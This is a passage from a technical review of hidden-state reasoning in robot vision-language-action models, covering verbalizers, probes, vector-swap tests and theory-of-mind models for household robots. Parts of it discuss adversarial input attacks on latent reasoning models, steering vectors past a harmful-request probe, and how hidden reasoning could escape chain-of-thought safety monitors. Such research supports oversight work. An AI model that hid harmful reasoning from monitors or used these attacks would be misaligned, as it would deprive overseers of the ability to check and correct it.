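On BridgeData V2, VisualThink-VLA took 0.367 seconds per step and embodied chain-of-thought took 8.377 seconds, making VisualThink-VLA 22.8 times as fast. That baseline is unusually slow, since Duan and colleagues measured 5.0 to 5.6 seconds for the original method on a consumer graphics card, and Chen and colleagues measured two to three seconds. In the BridgeData V2 comparison, another reasoning model, DeepThinkVLA-RL, took 1.204 seconds, about 3.3 times as long as VisualThink-VLA. But it succeeded in only 27.93% of cases, compared with 85.09% for embodied chain-of-thought,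 so it isn't a good alternative baseline.

Gao and colleagues report the highest success rate on most of their benchmarks. Their method replaces the part of a trace that describes the scene, but it has no direct equivalent of the plan or the current subtask. It may therefore suit a motor controller better than a planner that must decide what to fetch and for whom.

### What a person can still read

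None of these systems writes a trace before acting, but they differ in what they leave behind.

| System | What it computes before acting | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LaRA-VLA | Three vectors and predicted image vectors | Which vector stands for the subtask, box or motion, but not its content |
| Fast-ThinkAct | Six vectors and a path | Five points on the camera image, and optional text from the verbalizer |
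| DualCoT-VLA | 20 vectors | Optional text and depth maps from separate decoders |
| AVA-VLA | Up to five revisions of one state | The number of revisions, the gate's score, and a few facts that probes can extract |
| Continuous Reasoning | Several vectors | No text, since the method never decodes them |
| VisualThink-VLA | Vectors for the selected evidence | Which kinds of evidence the router selected, and the tools' output |

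VisualThink-VLA leaves the most direct record of what the robot perceived. If the arm reaches for a hammer when someone asked for a screwdriver, an investigator can check whether the object detector put its box around the hammer. A selected box doesn't prove that the policy used it, so Gao and colleagues designed tests that change the evidence and check whether the action depends on it. The record also doesn't show what the robot plans to do with an object, such as give an apple to Alice.

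Fast-ThinkAct's path is easy to understand because a person can see on the image where the robot plans to move. However, the action model doesn't receive the five points that make up the path. It uses internal vectors from earlier layers at the same positions, and the network computes the points separately at the end. The arm could therefore deviate from the displayed path, and an operator who moved one of the points wouldn't change the arm's movement.

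When the reasoning moves into hidden states, operators can no longer correct it by hand, as they could with written traces in the experiments of Zawalski and colleagues. They could still rephrase the instruction and let the model compute new hidden states, but in those experiments correcting the instruction helped less than correcting the trace.

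## Recovering an explanation from hidden reasoning

People can't read hidden vectors directly. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latent Space* that the individual numbers in such a vector don't correspond in any simple way to things a person would recognise, such as an object or a direction. Researchers instead use verbalizers, which turn the vectors into sentences, and probes, which predict one particular fact from the vectors.

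### How Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer works

To build the verbalizer for Fast-ThinkAct's six vectors, Huang and colleagues started with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and gave each of its layers an additional connection through which it draws on the vectors. They trained it in two phases:

1. For 3,000 steps, the verbalizer learned to reproduce the teacher's best written trace from the student's vectors. The student kept learning too, so the vectors and the verbalizer adapted to each other.
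2. For the last 1,500 steps, the verbalizer's weights stayed fixed, and only the student kept learning, now from the preference between the teacher's best and worst traces.

The robot doesn't need the verbalizer to act. Anyone who wants an explanation can pass the six vectors to the verbalizer while the arm is moving, so producing the text needn't delay the action.

In one published example, the model must determine from a video whether a robot arm has picked up a glass, which it has. The teacher's 69-word trace mentions the cluttered table and the objects that the arm avoids. The 35-word text decoded from the student's vectors describes the arm aligning with the glass, gripping it and lifting it without tipping or slipping, and concludes that the task succeeded.

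The decoded text is clear and gives the right answer, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the vectors. A language model given only the fact that a robot had successfully picked up a glass could have written nearly the same sentences. A better test would decode vectors from a video in which the glass slips and check whether the text mentions the slip.

The wording can also suggest a thought process that never took place. In another example, the decoded text contains "Wait" and "Hmm", as if the model had stopped to reconsider. The verbalizer probably picked up this style from its training texts. Both examples come from question answering, so they don't show how well the verbalizer would describe the robot's next movement.

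### Wrong text and right actions

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer occasionally writes plausible but inaccurate descriptions, as other language models do. They add that these errors don't affect the robot's actions, because the action model uses the student's internal representation of the path and never receives the text.

This separation protects the robot from errors in the text, but it also means that good behaviour isn't evidence that the text is accurate. The robot might reach for the correct screwdriver while the decoded text mentions a hammer, and an operator who trusted the text would stop the robot unnecessarily. It would be more dangerous if the text described the arm moving around a child's hand when the planned movement went straight towards it. Comparing the text with the five path points that Fast-ThinkAct displays on the camera image would catch some of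 these mismatches, although the arm can deviate from those points too.

Training doesn't directly penalise false sentences either. The rewards used to rank the teacher's traces depend on the planned path and on answers to questions, so a trace with a wrong detail can still rank highest. The verbalizer then learns to reproduce that detail.

### Reading one fact at a time

A probe is easier to check than a verbalizer because it gives a single answer to compare with a measurement. *Think Less, Act Early* describes three probes for AVA-VLA, which revises a single hidden state up to five times before acting. With AVA-VLA's weights fixed, the probes, which are small models, learned to predict the position of the robot's hand, the state of its gripper, and its progress towards the current subgoal.

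| Version of the model | Average error in hand position | Gripper state correct | Variation in progress explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden reasoning | 2.71 cm | 89.1% | 58% |
| Hidden reasoning without reinforcement learning | 1.94 cm | 92.7% | 73% |
| Full AVA-VLA | 1.39 cm | 96.2% | 84% |

A probe can predict the gripper state correctly 89.1% of the time even when the model does no hidden reasoning (first row), so the full model's 96.2% is less impressive than it would look alone. The full model still does clearly better, with about half the position error and a third as many gripper errors.

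AVA-VLA also receives the gripper state and the arm's joint positions as inputs, and the joint positions determine where the hand is. Two of the probes therefore recover facts that the robot's log would contain anyway. The progress probe is more useful to an investigator because no sensor measures progress directly. If the arm hovers over a cup, a low progress reading would suggest that the model hasn't encoded the grasp as finished.

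None of the probes identifies which object the robot is targeting or why. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so it can't reveal a mistake that nobody anticipated. *Think Less, Act Early* acknowledges that these readings don't fully explain each decision.

### Does the policy use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that a vector contains some information, but the policy may not use it. AVA-VLA's action network receives the hidden state together with the encoded camera image. Even if a probe could read a cup's position from the hidden state, the action network might take the position from the image instead. The arm would then reach the cup even when the hidden state encoded the wrong position.

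To find out, someone has to change the hidden state and watch the arm. This is simple with a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden state $z$ by a set of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$ to get its reading, $w \cdot z + b$. The smallest change that raises the reading by $\delta$ is

$$z' = z + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

With $\delta$ set to 5 cm, the cup position read by the probe shifts 5 cm to the right while the camera image stays the same. If the arm also reaches further to the right, the policy was probably using the information the probe reads. If the arm still reaches the real cup, the policy was probably using position information from elsewhere.

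The test can produce false positives and false negatives. The altered state may be one the model never produces, so an odd movement could be a reaction to unfamiliar input. The policy might read the cup's position from a different part of the vector than the probe does, so the arm would not respond to the change even though the hidden state matters. Inserting a whole hidden state from a scene where the cup was further to the right makes the second problem less likely, but it also changes everything else the state encodes.

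*Think Less, Act Early* reports no test that changes the hidden state. In a cruder test, Bai and colleagues ran LaRA-VLA without its hidden vectors, and success dropped slightly. If that drop is real, the vectors influence the actions, but the result doesn't show which information in them matters.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota changed the scene instead and watched how their model's hidden vectors responded. They asked a two-armed robot to pick up a pair of green socks. In one run, the socks suddenly moved from left to right while the robot was working. The vectors at first resembled those from runs with the socks on the left, but ended up close to those from runs with the socks on the right. In another run, a person threw various objects into view, and the vectors hardly changed until the green socks appeared.

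So the vectors seem to track what matters for the task. But the part of the model that generates movements also has access to the scene, so the arm might have followed the socks even without the vectors.

### Swapping hidden reasoning between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied Coconut, the method that feeds a model's own hidden vectors back into it, by changing those vectors directly. They trained four open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and five hidden vectors each, but none of these models controls a robot.

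In one test, the models received each multiple-choice exam question with the reasoning they had produced for a different question. A model that relies on its reasoning should then change many of its answers.

| Model | Answers changed after swapping written reasoning | Answers changed after swapping hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.3% | 11.4% |
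| Falcon 3 7B | 74.9% | 23.1% |

Swapping the text lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points, while swapping the vectors lowered it by 3.4 points at most.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues also trained a probe to recognise harmful requests, then used it to shift each model's internal vectors until the probe no longer detected one. GPT-4o judged whether the model's response changed as intended. Shifting the vectors behind written reasoning worked at least half the time in the two Llama models and about 12% of the time in the other two. Shifting Coconut's hidden vectors worked less than 10% of the time in every model.

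They conclude that the hidden vectors are placeholders that contain little of the reasoning. But the models in these tests had learned to use Coconut on logic puzzles, not exam questions, and they may have had little need for hidden reasoning on the exam. A swapped text may also state the answer to the other question, which the model can copy. A swap between logic puzzles would be a fairer test of whether the vectors matter.

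In another experiment, Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether a model with hidden reasoning learns shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 with Coconut on questions where about 75% of the correct answers were option C. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after training on the original questions. This shows that Coconut doesn't prevent shortcuts, but showing that it encourages them would also require testing a model that was trained on the same skewed questions and reasons only in text.

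A robot could learn a similar shortcut if the cup was usually on the left in its training data. When the cup is on the right, a reader could spot the error in a written trace that places it on the left, but could not spot it in the hidden vectors without a probe trained to detect the cup's position.

### Small changes to the input

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found that the influence of hidden vectors varies greatly between models. They tested five language models on mathematical word problems and three vision-language models on questions about images, but no robot policies.

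They first looked for small input changes that cause errors without changing the correct answer. For the word problems, they used the model's weights to find a few tokens to put before the question. For the images, they altered the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. On one set of word problems, the added tokens reduced the accuracy of CODI, a latent reasoning model, from 56% to 4%. Llama 3.2, the model CODI builds on, reasons in text and fell from 41% to 25%.

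The models that reason in text were usually more robust, but not immune. On one image benchmark, a model without latent reasoning fell from 42% to 9%. The method of attack may also explain some of the gap, since harmful tokens are probably easier to find when only a few hidden steps separate the question from the answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues then gave each model the original question together with the hidden vectors it had produced for the altered one:

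| Model | Task | Accuracy with its own vectors | Accuracy with vectors from the altered question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | Word problems | 56.0% | 33.0% |
| CoLaR | Word problems | 27.3% | 1.0% |
| RoT | Word problems | 24.3% | 23.7% |
| LVR | Image questions | 72.0% | 72.0% |

CoLaR evidently depends on its hidden vectors, while RoT hardly does. LVR also scored 72% with its vectors set to zero. Across the three image models and three benchmarks, swapping the vectors lowered scores by at most 5 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by at most about 8. The image models apparently determine most of their answers before the hidden reasoning begins.

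On one benchmark, the hidden vectors of SkiLa, another of the image models, were about as similar between two different questions as between the original and altered versions of the same question. A verbalizer attached to SkiLa would therefore receive almost the same input each time. Unless the small differences carried the relevant information, any detailed explanation would come mostly from the verbalizer's own learned language patterns.

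VLAs may behave differently because their training often requires the hidden vectors to help predict movements, paths or future images. A developer would have to repeat the swap on the robot's own model before treating text decoded from its vectors as an account of its decisions.

### The argument for text that people can monitor

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gives developers an unusual safety opportunity, because an automated monitor can read it and flag an intention to misbehave. In an ordinary transformer, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, which people can usually understand. A model that feeds its vectors back into itself can carry out such a chain without writing anything, so Korbak and colleagues warn that latent reasoning could remove the text a monitor needs. *Reward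 Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) still lists latent reasoning as a reason for concern. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers might have to train another model to translate a system's reasoning into text. Such a translator could make the same kinds of mistakes as Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer.

Written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Korbak and colleagues concede that it is incomplete and can look harmless while the harmful reasoning takes place in hidden states, especially when a task doesn't require the model to write out its reasoning. Many robot movements don't require this, since policies that write no reasoning trace often do nearly as well as those that write one. Hiding the reasoning therefore probably reduces oversight less in a controller that moves an arm than in a planner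 that decides whom to help. But text written before an action can at least influence it, as Lin and colleagues showed by altering a driving model's traces. The text from Fast-ThinkAct's verbalizer has no influence on the movement, so a safety monitor would need separate evidence that the text is accurate.

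## Modelling beliefs and goals without writing them out

Zhang and colleagues propose an implicit mental-state model for MindPower. The model would have to track what Alice believes about her apple, use that to decide how to help, and still let a person check what it has inferred about her. This is harder than guiding a robot arm to a cup, which a hidden vector can do even if nobody can translate it into a sentence.

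### Whose apple is where

The robot must not confuse where the apple is, where it thinks the apple is, and where Alice thinks it is. In the apple scene, the three develop as follows:

| Event | Apple's actual place | Robot's belief | Alice's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the apple on the table and leaves | Table | Table | Table |
| David puts it in the refrigerator | Refrigerator | Refrigerator | Table |
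| Alice returns | Refrigerator | Refrigerator | Table |
| Alice looks at the empty table | Refrigerator | Refrigerator | Unknown |

A simple rule produces the first three rows. If $s_t$ is the apple's place at time $t$ and $b^i_t$ is where party $i$ thinks it is, then

$$b^i_t = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } i \text{ sees where the apple is} \\ b^i_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last row needs an additional rule, because Alice can learn that the apple isn't on the table without seeing where it is. In MindPower's reference chain, she still thinks the apple is on the table while she walks around searching, although by then she has probably seen the empty table. She needs the same help whether or not she still believes this, so the commands don't show the difference.

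The robot can store only its own belief about where the apple is. If David carries the apple out of the camera's view, that belief becomes outdated too. A careful design would therefore record where and when the robot last saw the apple.

A difference between the robot's belief and Alice's isn't enough to justify helping. If Alice is looking for her phone, her mistake about the apple does no harm, so the robot also has to infer her goal. Fung and colleagues would add her attention, her memories and her beliefs about other people's beliefs. They specify all of these as text descriptions, but a robot could store them in other forms:

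| Form | How it might store Alice's belief | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Learned vector | A few hundred numbers | Nothing without a probe or verbalizer |
| Probabilistic model | Table 88%, refrigerator 12% | The probabilities and the assumptions behind them |
| Symbolic record | Apple: table | The entry itself |

### Learned vectors

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict other agents by observing them. One part of the network turns each of an agent's past episodes $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds these up to describe the agent's character. Another part combines that vector with the current episode so far, $\tau_{\text{now}}$, to describe the agent's present mental state:

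$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g(\tau_{\text{now}},\, e_{\text{char}})$$

A third part of the network uses both vectors and the current situation to predict what the agent will do. For Alice, the character vector might encode that she usually leaves her food in the kitchen, and the mental-state vector might encode that she left before David moved the apple. The network could then predict, without generating any text, that she will walk to the table.

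Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on simulated agents in small grid worlds. When those agents had a limited view, the network learned to predict behaviour caused by false beliefs, without labels for those beliefs. They also trained a version to predict the beliefs themselves, which makes them readable. They could do this because they had trained the simulated agents to estimate where objects were, and those estimates served as labels. No such labels exist for Alice, so a household robot would need annotators or some other source.

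A correct prediction can also come from a memorised pattern. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes an analysis of ToMnet-N, a related network that predicted agents' paths accurately. About 10% of its training data was false-belief scenes, and the analysis attributes its success mainly to patterns in that data. Such a network might learn that people return to an object's old place if someone moves it while they are away. This pattern correctly predicts where Alice will go unless David phones to tell her he put the apple in the refrigerator. A model of her belief would then predict that she goes to the refrigerator, but a network relying on the memorised pattern would still predict that she goes to the table.

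Robotics researchers have used similar vectors to represent a partner's strategy. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) presents LILI, which learns how a partner's strategy changes in response to the robot. LILI worked well against another robot in a puck-blocking game. The researchers dropped their plan to test it against people because the learned policy was too brittle. It blocked with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shot was imperfect.

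Its successor is designed for partners who change. The robot predicts a partner's current strategy from its own states, actions and rewards in earlier interactions (*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, 2022). Simulations and a user study in *RILI* (2022) suggest that this works with people whose behaviour is new to the robot, though it may fail if they differ too much from earlier partners.

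A strategy vector may not capture the partner's beliefs, however. It could encode that Alice goes to the table first without encoding whether she thinks the apple is there or just likes to sit down. The robot should correct her only in the first case. These systems also use their predictions to influence the partner so that the robot earns more reward. In a home, people would have good reason to want to inspect a hidden model used for that purpose.

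### Probabilities over beliefs and goals

A probabilistic model makes its assumptions about Alice explicit, for example that she believes what she sees and usually takes an efficient route to what she wants. Bayesian inverse planning uses such a model to work backwards from her movements to the beliefs and goals that would best explain them.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, built such a system, called LIRAS. It works in four steps:

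1. A vision-language model receives a description of the situation and writes a small program that defines the objects, the possible actions and their effects.
2. It also writes down which beliefs and goals the observed agent could have, and what the agent can see.
3. It goes through each video frame one grid cell at a time and records what is there.
4. Separate software calculates how probable each combination of beliefs and goals is, given what the agent did.

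The calculation assumes that an agent with mental state $m$ in situation $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid m, s) \propto \exp\!\big(\hat{Q}_m(s, a)\big)$$

where $\hat{Q}_m(s,a)$ estimates how useful the action is for reaching the agent's goal. Better actions are more likely, but the agent sometimes makes poor choices.

Suppose the robot comes in late and doesn't know whether Alice saw David move the apple. It assigns 50% to each possibility. Suppose also that Alice wants the apple, and that a step towards the place where she thinks it is has a value of 2 and a step towards the other place has a value of 0. If she thinks it is on the table, she steps towards the table with probability

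$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^0} \approx 0.88$$

If she thinks it is in the refrigerator, the probability that she steps towards the table is only 0.12. After one such step, the robot can estimate an 88% probability that she has a false belief, and after a second step 98%. To avoid interrupting her needlessly, the robot can wait for the second step.

Such cases have no objectively correct probability, so Ying and colleagues measured how closely LIRAS agreed with people. In one test, a student walks across a campus to choose a food truck, and some trucks are out of sight. In another, an astronaut crosses different types of terrain. In a third, two players cooperate in a maze with locked doors. The table gives correlations with human judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

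| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without the inference software | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| The student's preferences | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| The cost of each terrain to the astronaut | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| The goal of the two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

In the middle column, a language model received the same symbolic description but had to estimate the answers itself. It did very badly on beliefs, so the explicit calculation contributes most of the benefit there. LIRAS had no advantage over o3 in the last two rows. Newer models may do better than o3, which dates from 2025.

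LIRAS still generates text because it has to write a program. A household robot might write the program once for each home and then update only the probabilities, which takes no tokens. But Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS only in grid worlds with clear rules and an explicit list of possible actions. Real kitchens are continuous spaces, and people rarely explain the rules for using them.

The calculation can also become slow. If each of ten objects could be in ten places, Alice could have any of 10 billion combinations of beliefs about them. If the robot tracks each object separately, it needs only 100 probabilities, but it can't represent that a cup and its saucer usually move together. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose a neural network partly to avoid such slow inference while watching an agent.

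### A compact symbolic record

Zhang and colleagues already use a short notation for mental states when they calculate MindPower's reward. The next table applies their templates to the belief layer of the apple scene.

| What the prose expresses | The same belief in MindPower's notation |
|---|---|
| Alice is looking for the apple | `attribute_belief(robot, searching(apple))` |
| She thinks it is on the table | `attribute_belief(robot, alice_believes(apple_on(table)))` |
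| It is actually in the refrigerator | `hold_true_belief(robot, apple_on(refrigerator))` |

Having the robot output this notation instead of prose is only an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it. The searching template has no slot for the person searching, so it would need one in a home with both Alice and David.

The notation would probably save no tokens as written. The 29 words of the original belief layer come to about 39 tokens, while the three lines of notation would take about 45, because a typical tokenizer splits names like `attribute_belief` into several pieces and also needs tokens for the brackets. A shorter format, such as "apple: robot fridge, Alice table; Alice wants apple", would need about 15.

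The robot could save more tokens by rewriting only the entries that change. When David moves the apple, the robot's entry changes from "table" to "refrigerator" and Alice's stays the same, which takes only a handful of tokens. If nothing changes for ten minutes, the robot writes nothing, but the record remains readable. MindClaw's table of beliefs works similarly, although its token counts cover the entire system rather than the table alone.

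A record like this can also be more faithful than prose. Ordinary software could compare the entries and have the robot help only if Alice wants the apple and her entry differs from the robot's. The entries would then determine when the robot helps, and correcting one would change its behaviour. The entries could still be wrong, because a neural network has to fill them in from video. They also leave out anything the designer didn't anticipate, such as Alice having hidden the apple from David as a joke.

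### Beliefs inside language models

Language models may already represent other people's beliefs internally, in which case a robot built on one wouldn't have to learn to do so from scratch. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such representations in Mistral-7B. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher's contents and trained probes to predict whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

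They trained a separate probe for each attention head, a small unit that moves information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the outputs of the most informative heads while it answered questions about the main character's beliefs. They shifted the outputs in the direction that the probes associated with the character believing a false statement.

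| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random shift | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief shift | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief shift | 63% | 74% | 38% |

For Mistral, the shift doubled accuracy on false beliefs and a random shift had no effect, so this direction influences the answers. DeepSeek also improved on false beliefs, but the share of stories where it got both versions right hardly changed. The shift may have just made DeepSeek more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

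A robot has to predict actions as well as beliefs. On questions about what the character would do next, using the direction found with the belief questions raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 30% to 40%, so some of the information carries over. The model still got most of these questions wrong.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, arrives at its answers. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them thinks a container holds. The model appears to label characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. When asked, it uses these labels to find the right drink in the story.

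The evidence comes from copying internal vectors from one story into another. In one example, the correct answer for the original story was coffee, its second drink, and the answer for the other story was tea, its first. When Prakash and colleagues copied the other story's vector at the final position in the middle layers, the model answered beer, the first drink in the original story. The vector must therefore have encoded "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". Copying the vector in the last layers did produce "tea". The pattern held across 80 test cases.

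They also added sentences about who could see whom. If Bob can't observe Carla, the right answer about what he thinks her container holds is "unknown". When they copied in the model's internal representation of a sentence saying he can observe her, the model's answer changed to the actual drink. The model therefore has something similar to the update rule for Alice, in which her belief depends on what she could see.

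Tracking beliefs is much easier in these stories than in a kitchen, because the text states who saw what. Prakash and colleagues also analysed only cases that the model answered correctly. They found similar mechanisms in models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters, but most VLAs in robot experiments are smaller.

### Beliefs inferred from video

GridToM, the dataset in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is closer to what a robot has to do. It contains 1,296 short videos with matching text, in which two agents move between three rooms. An agent can see out of its room only while the door is open. Li and colleagues applied the same probing and shifting methods to two open multimodal models with about 7 billion parameters each, and again found heads that distinguish correct from incorrect accounts of an agent's belief.

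The answers were much worse than this might suggest. The table shows how often each system was right about both versions of a scene, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. Guessing independently on each version would get both right 25% of the time.

| System | Video and text | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2-VL, unchanged | 23.6% | 5.2% |
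| Qwen2-VL, shifted | 31.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, unchanged | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, shifted | 22.0% | 16.4% |

With video and text, GPT-4o answered every question about false beliefs correctly but only 6.2% of those about true beliefs, as if the door were always closed. It would have received a perfect score on a test of false beliefs alone. A household robot with this bias would keep telling Alice about things she had just seen.

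Shifting the heads helped both open models, but with video alone they still scored below chance. Information that a probe can find inside a model may therefore do little to help the model answer. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better. But the gap between text and video matches MindPower's results for scenes with dialogue.

### Why results from arms and cars may not carry over

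TacitVLA and decide-then-explain achieved good results on manipulation and driving tasks without writing text before acting. In most of those tasks, the current camera image contains what the policy needs, such as the position of a cup or an arrow on the floor of a car park.

Alice's belief isn't visible in that way. Suppose she stands in the kitchen with the apple inside the closed refrigerator. In one history, she watched David put it there. In another, she was out of the room. The final image $o$ can be identical in both, so a policy that depends only on that image has to treat them the same:

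$$o_{\text{saw}} = o_{\text{missed}} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid o_{\text{saw}}) = \pi(a \mid o_{\text{missed}})$$

If the two histories are equally common and call for different actions, the policy can be right at most half the time. Training it on excellent written traces wouldn't help, because the missing information is in the past. The task is more like counting button presses, where TacitVLA needed its ledger, than putting a mushroom in a cup.

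*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), includes this difference in its definitions. In a purely physical model, the world's next state depends on its current state and the physical action. In a mental model, what a person does also depends on their memory. To predict what Alice will do, the robot has to estimate what she remembers, so it must itself remember what she had a chance to see.

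That memory can take forms other than text. MindPower's model can use 32 frames from the whole video, and Llama 3 can attend to the words of the story. But a robot that works in a home all day can't keep every frame in its input. Once the frames that show David with the apple are gone, the robot needs a lasting record of who saw what, whether in vectors, probabilities or symbols.

Errors about beliefs are also harder to notice. If a controller misjudges a cup's position, the next image shows the gripper in the wrong place, and the controller can correct it. But if the robot wrongly concludes that Alice saw David move the apple, it stays silent while she keeps searching, and the next image may show nothing that directly contradicts its estimate of her belief.

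Training data is another obstacle. MindPower has about a hundredth as many scenes as Bridge V2 has demonstrations, and many of its scenes share the same few plots. A model that learns beliefs only through their effect on actions would probably need many more scenes, including pairs where the final image is the same but the person's knowledge differs.

Such pairs would also be a good test of Zhang and colleagues' proposal. Researchers could train the same model to write the full chain, update a short symbolic record, or represent beliefs only internally, and then measure the tokens and time each version needs. They could also check how accurately a person can use the text, the record or a probe to identify what the robot thinks Alice believes. Changing that attributed belief from "table" to "refrigerator" would show whether the robot's decision to help depends on it. The belief experiments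 described here cover parts of this test, but they use stories, grid worlds and games, and none compares these three versions in a household robot.
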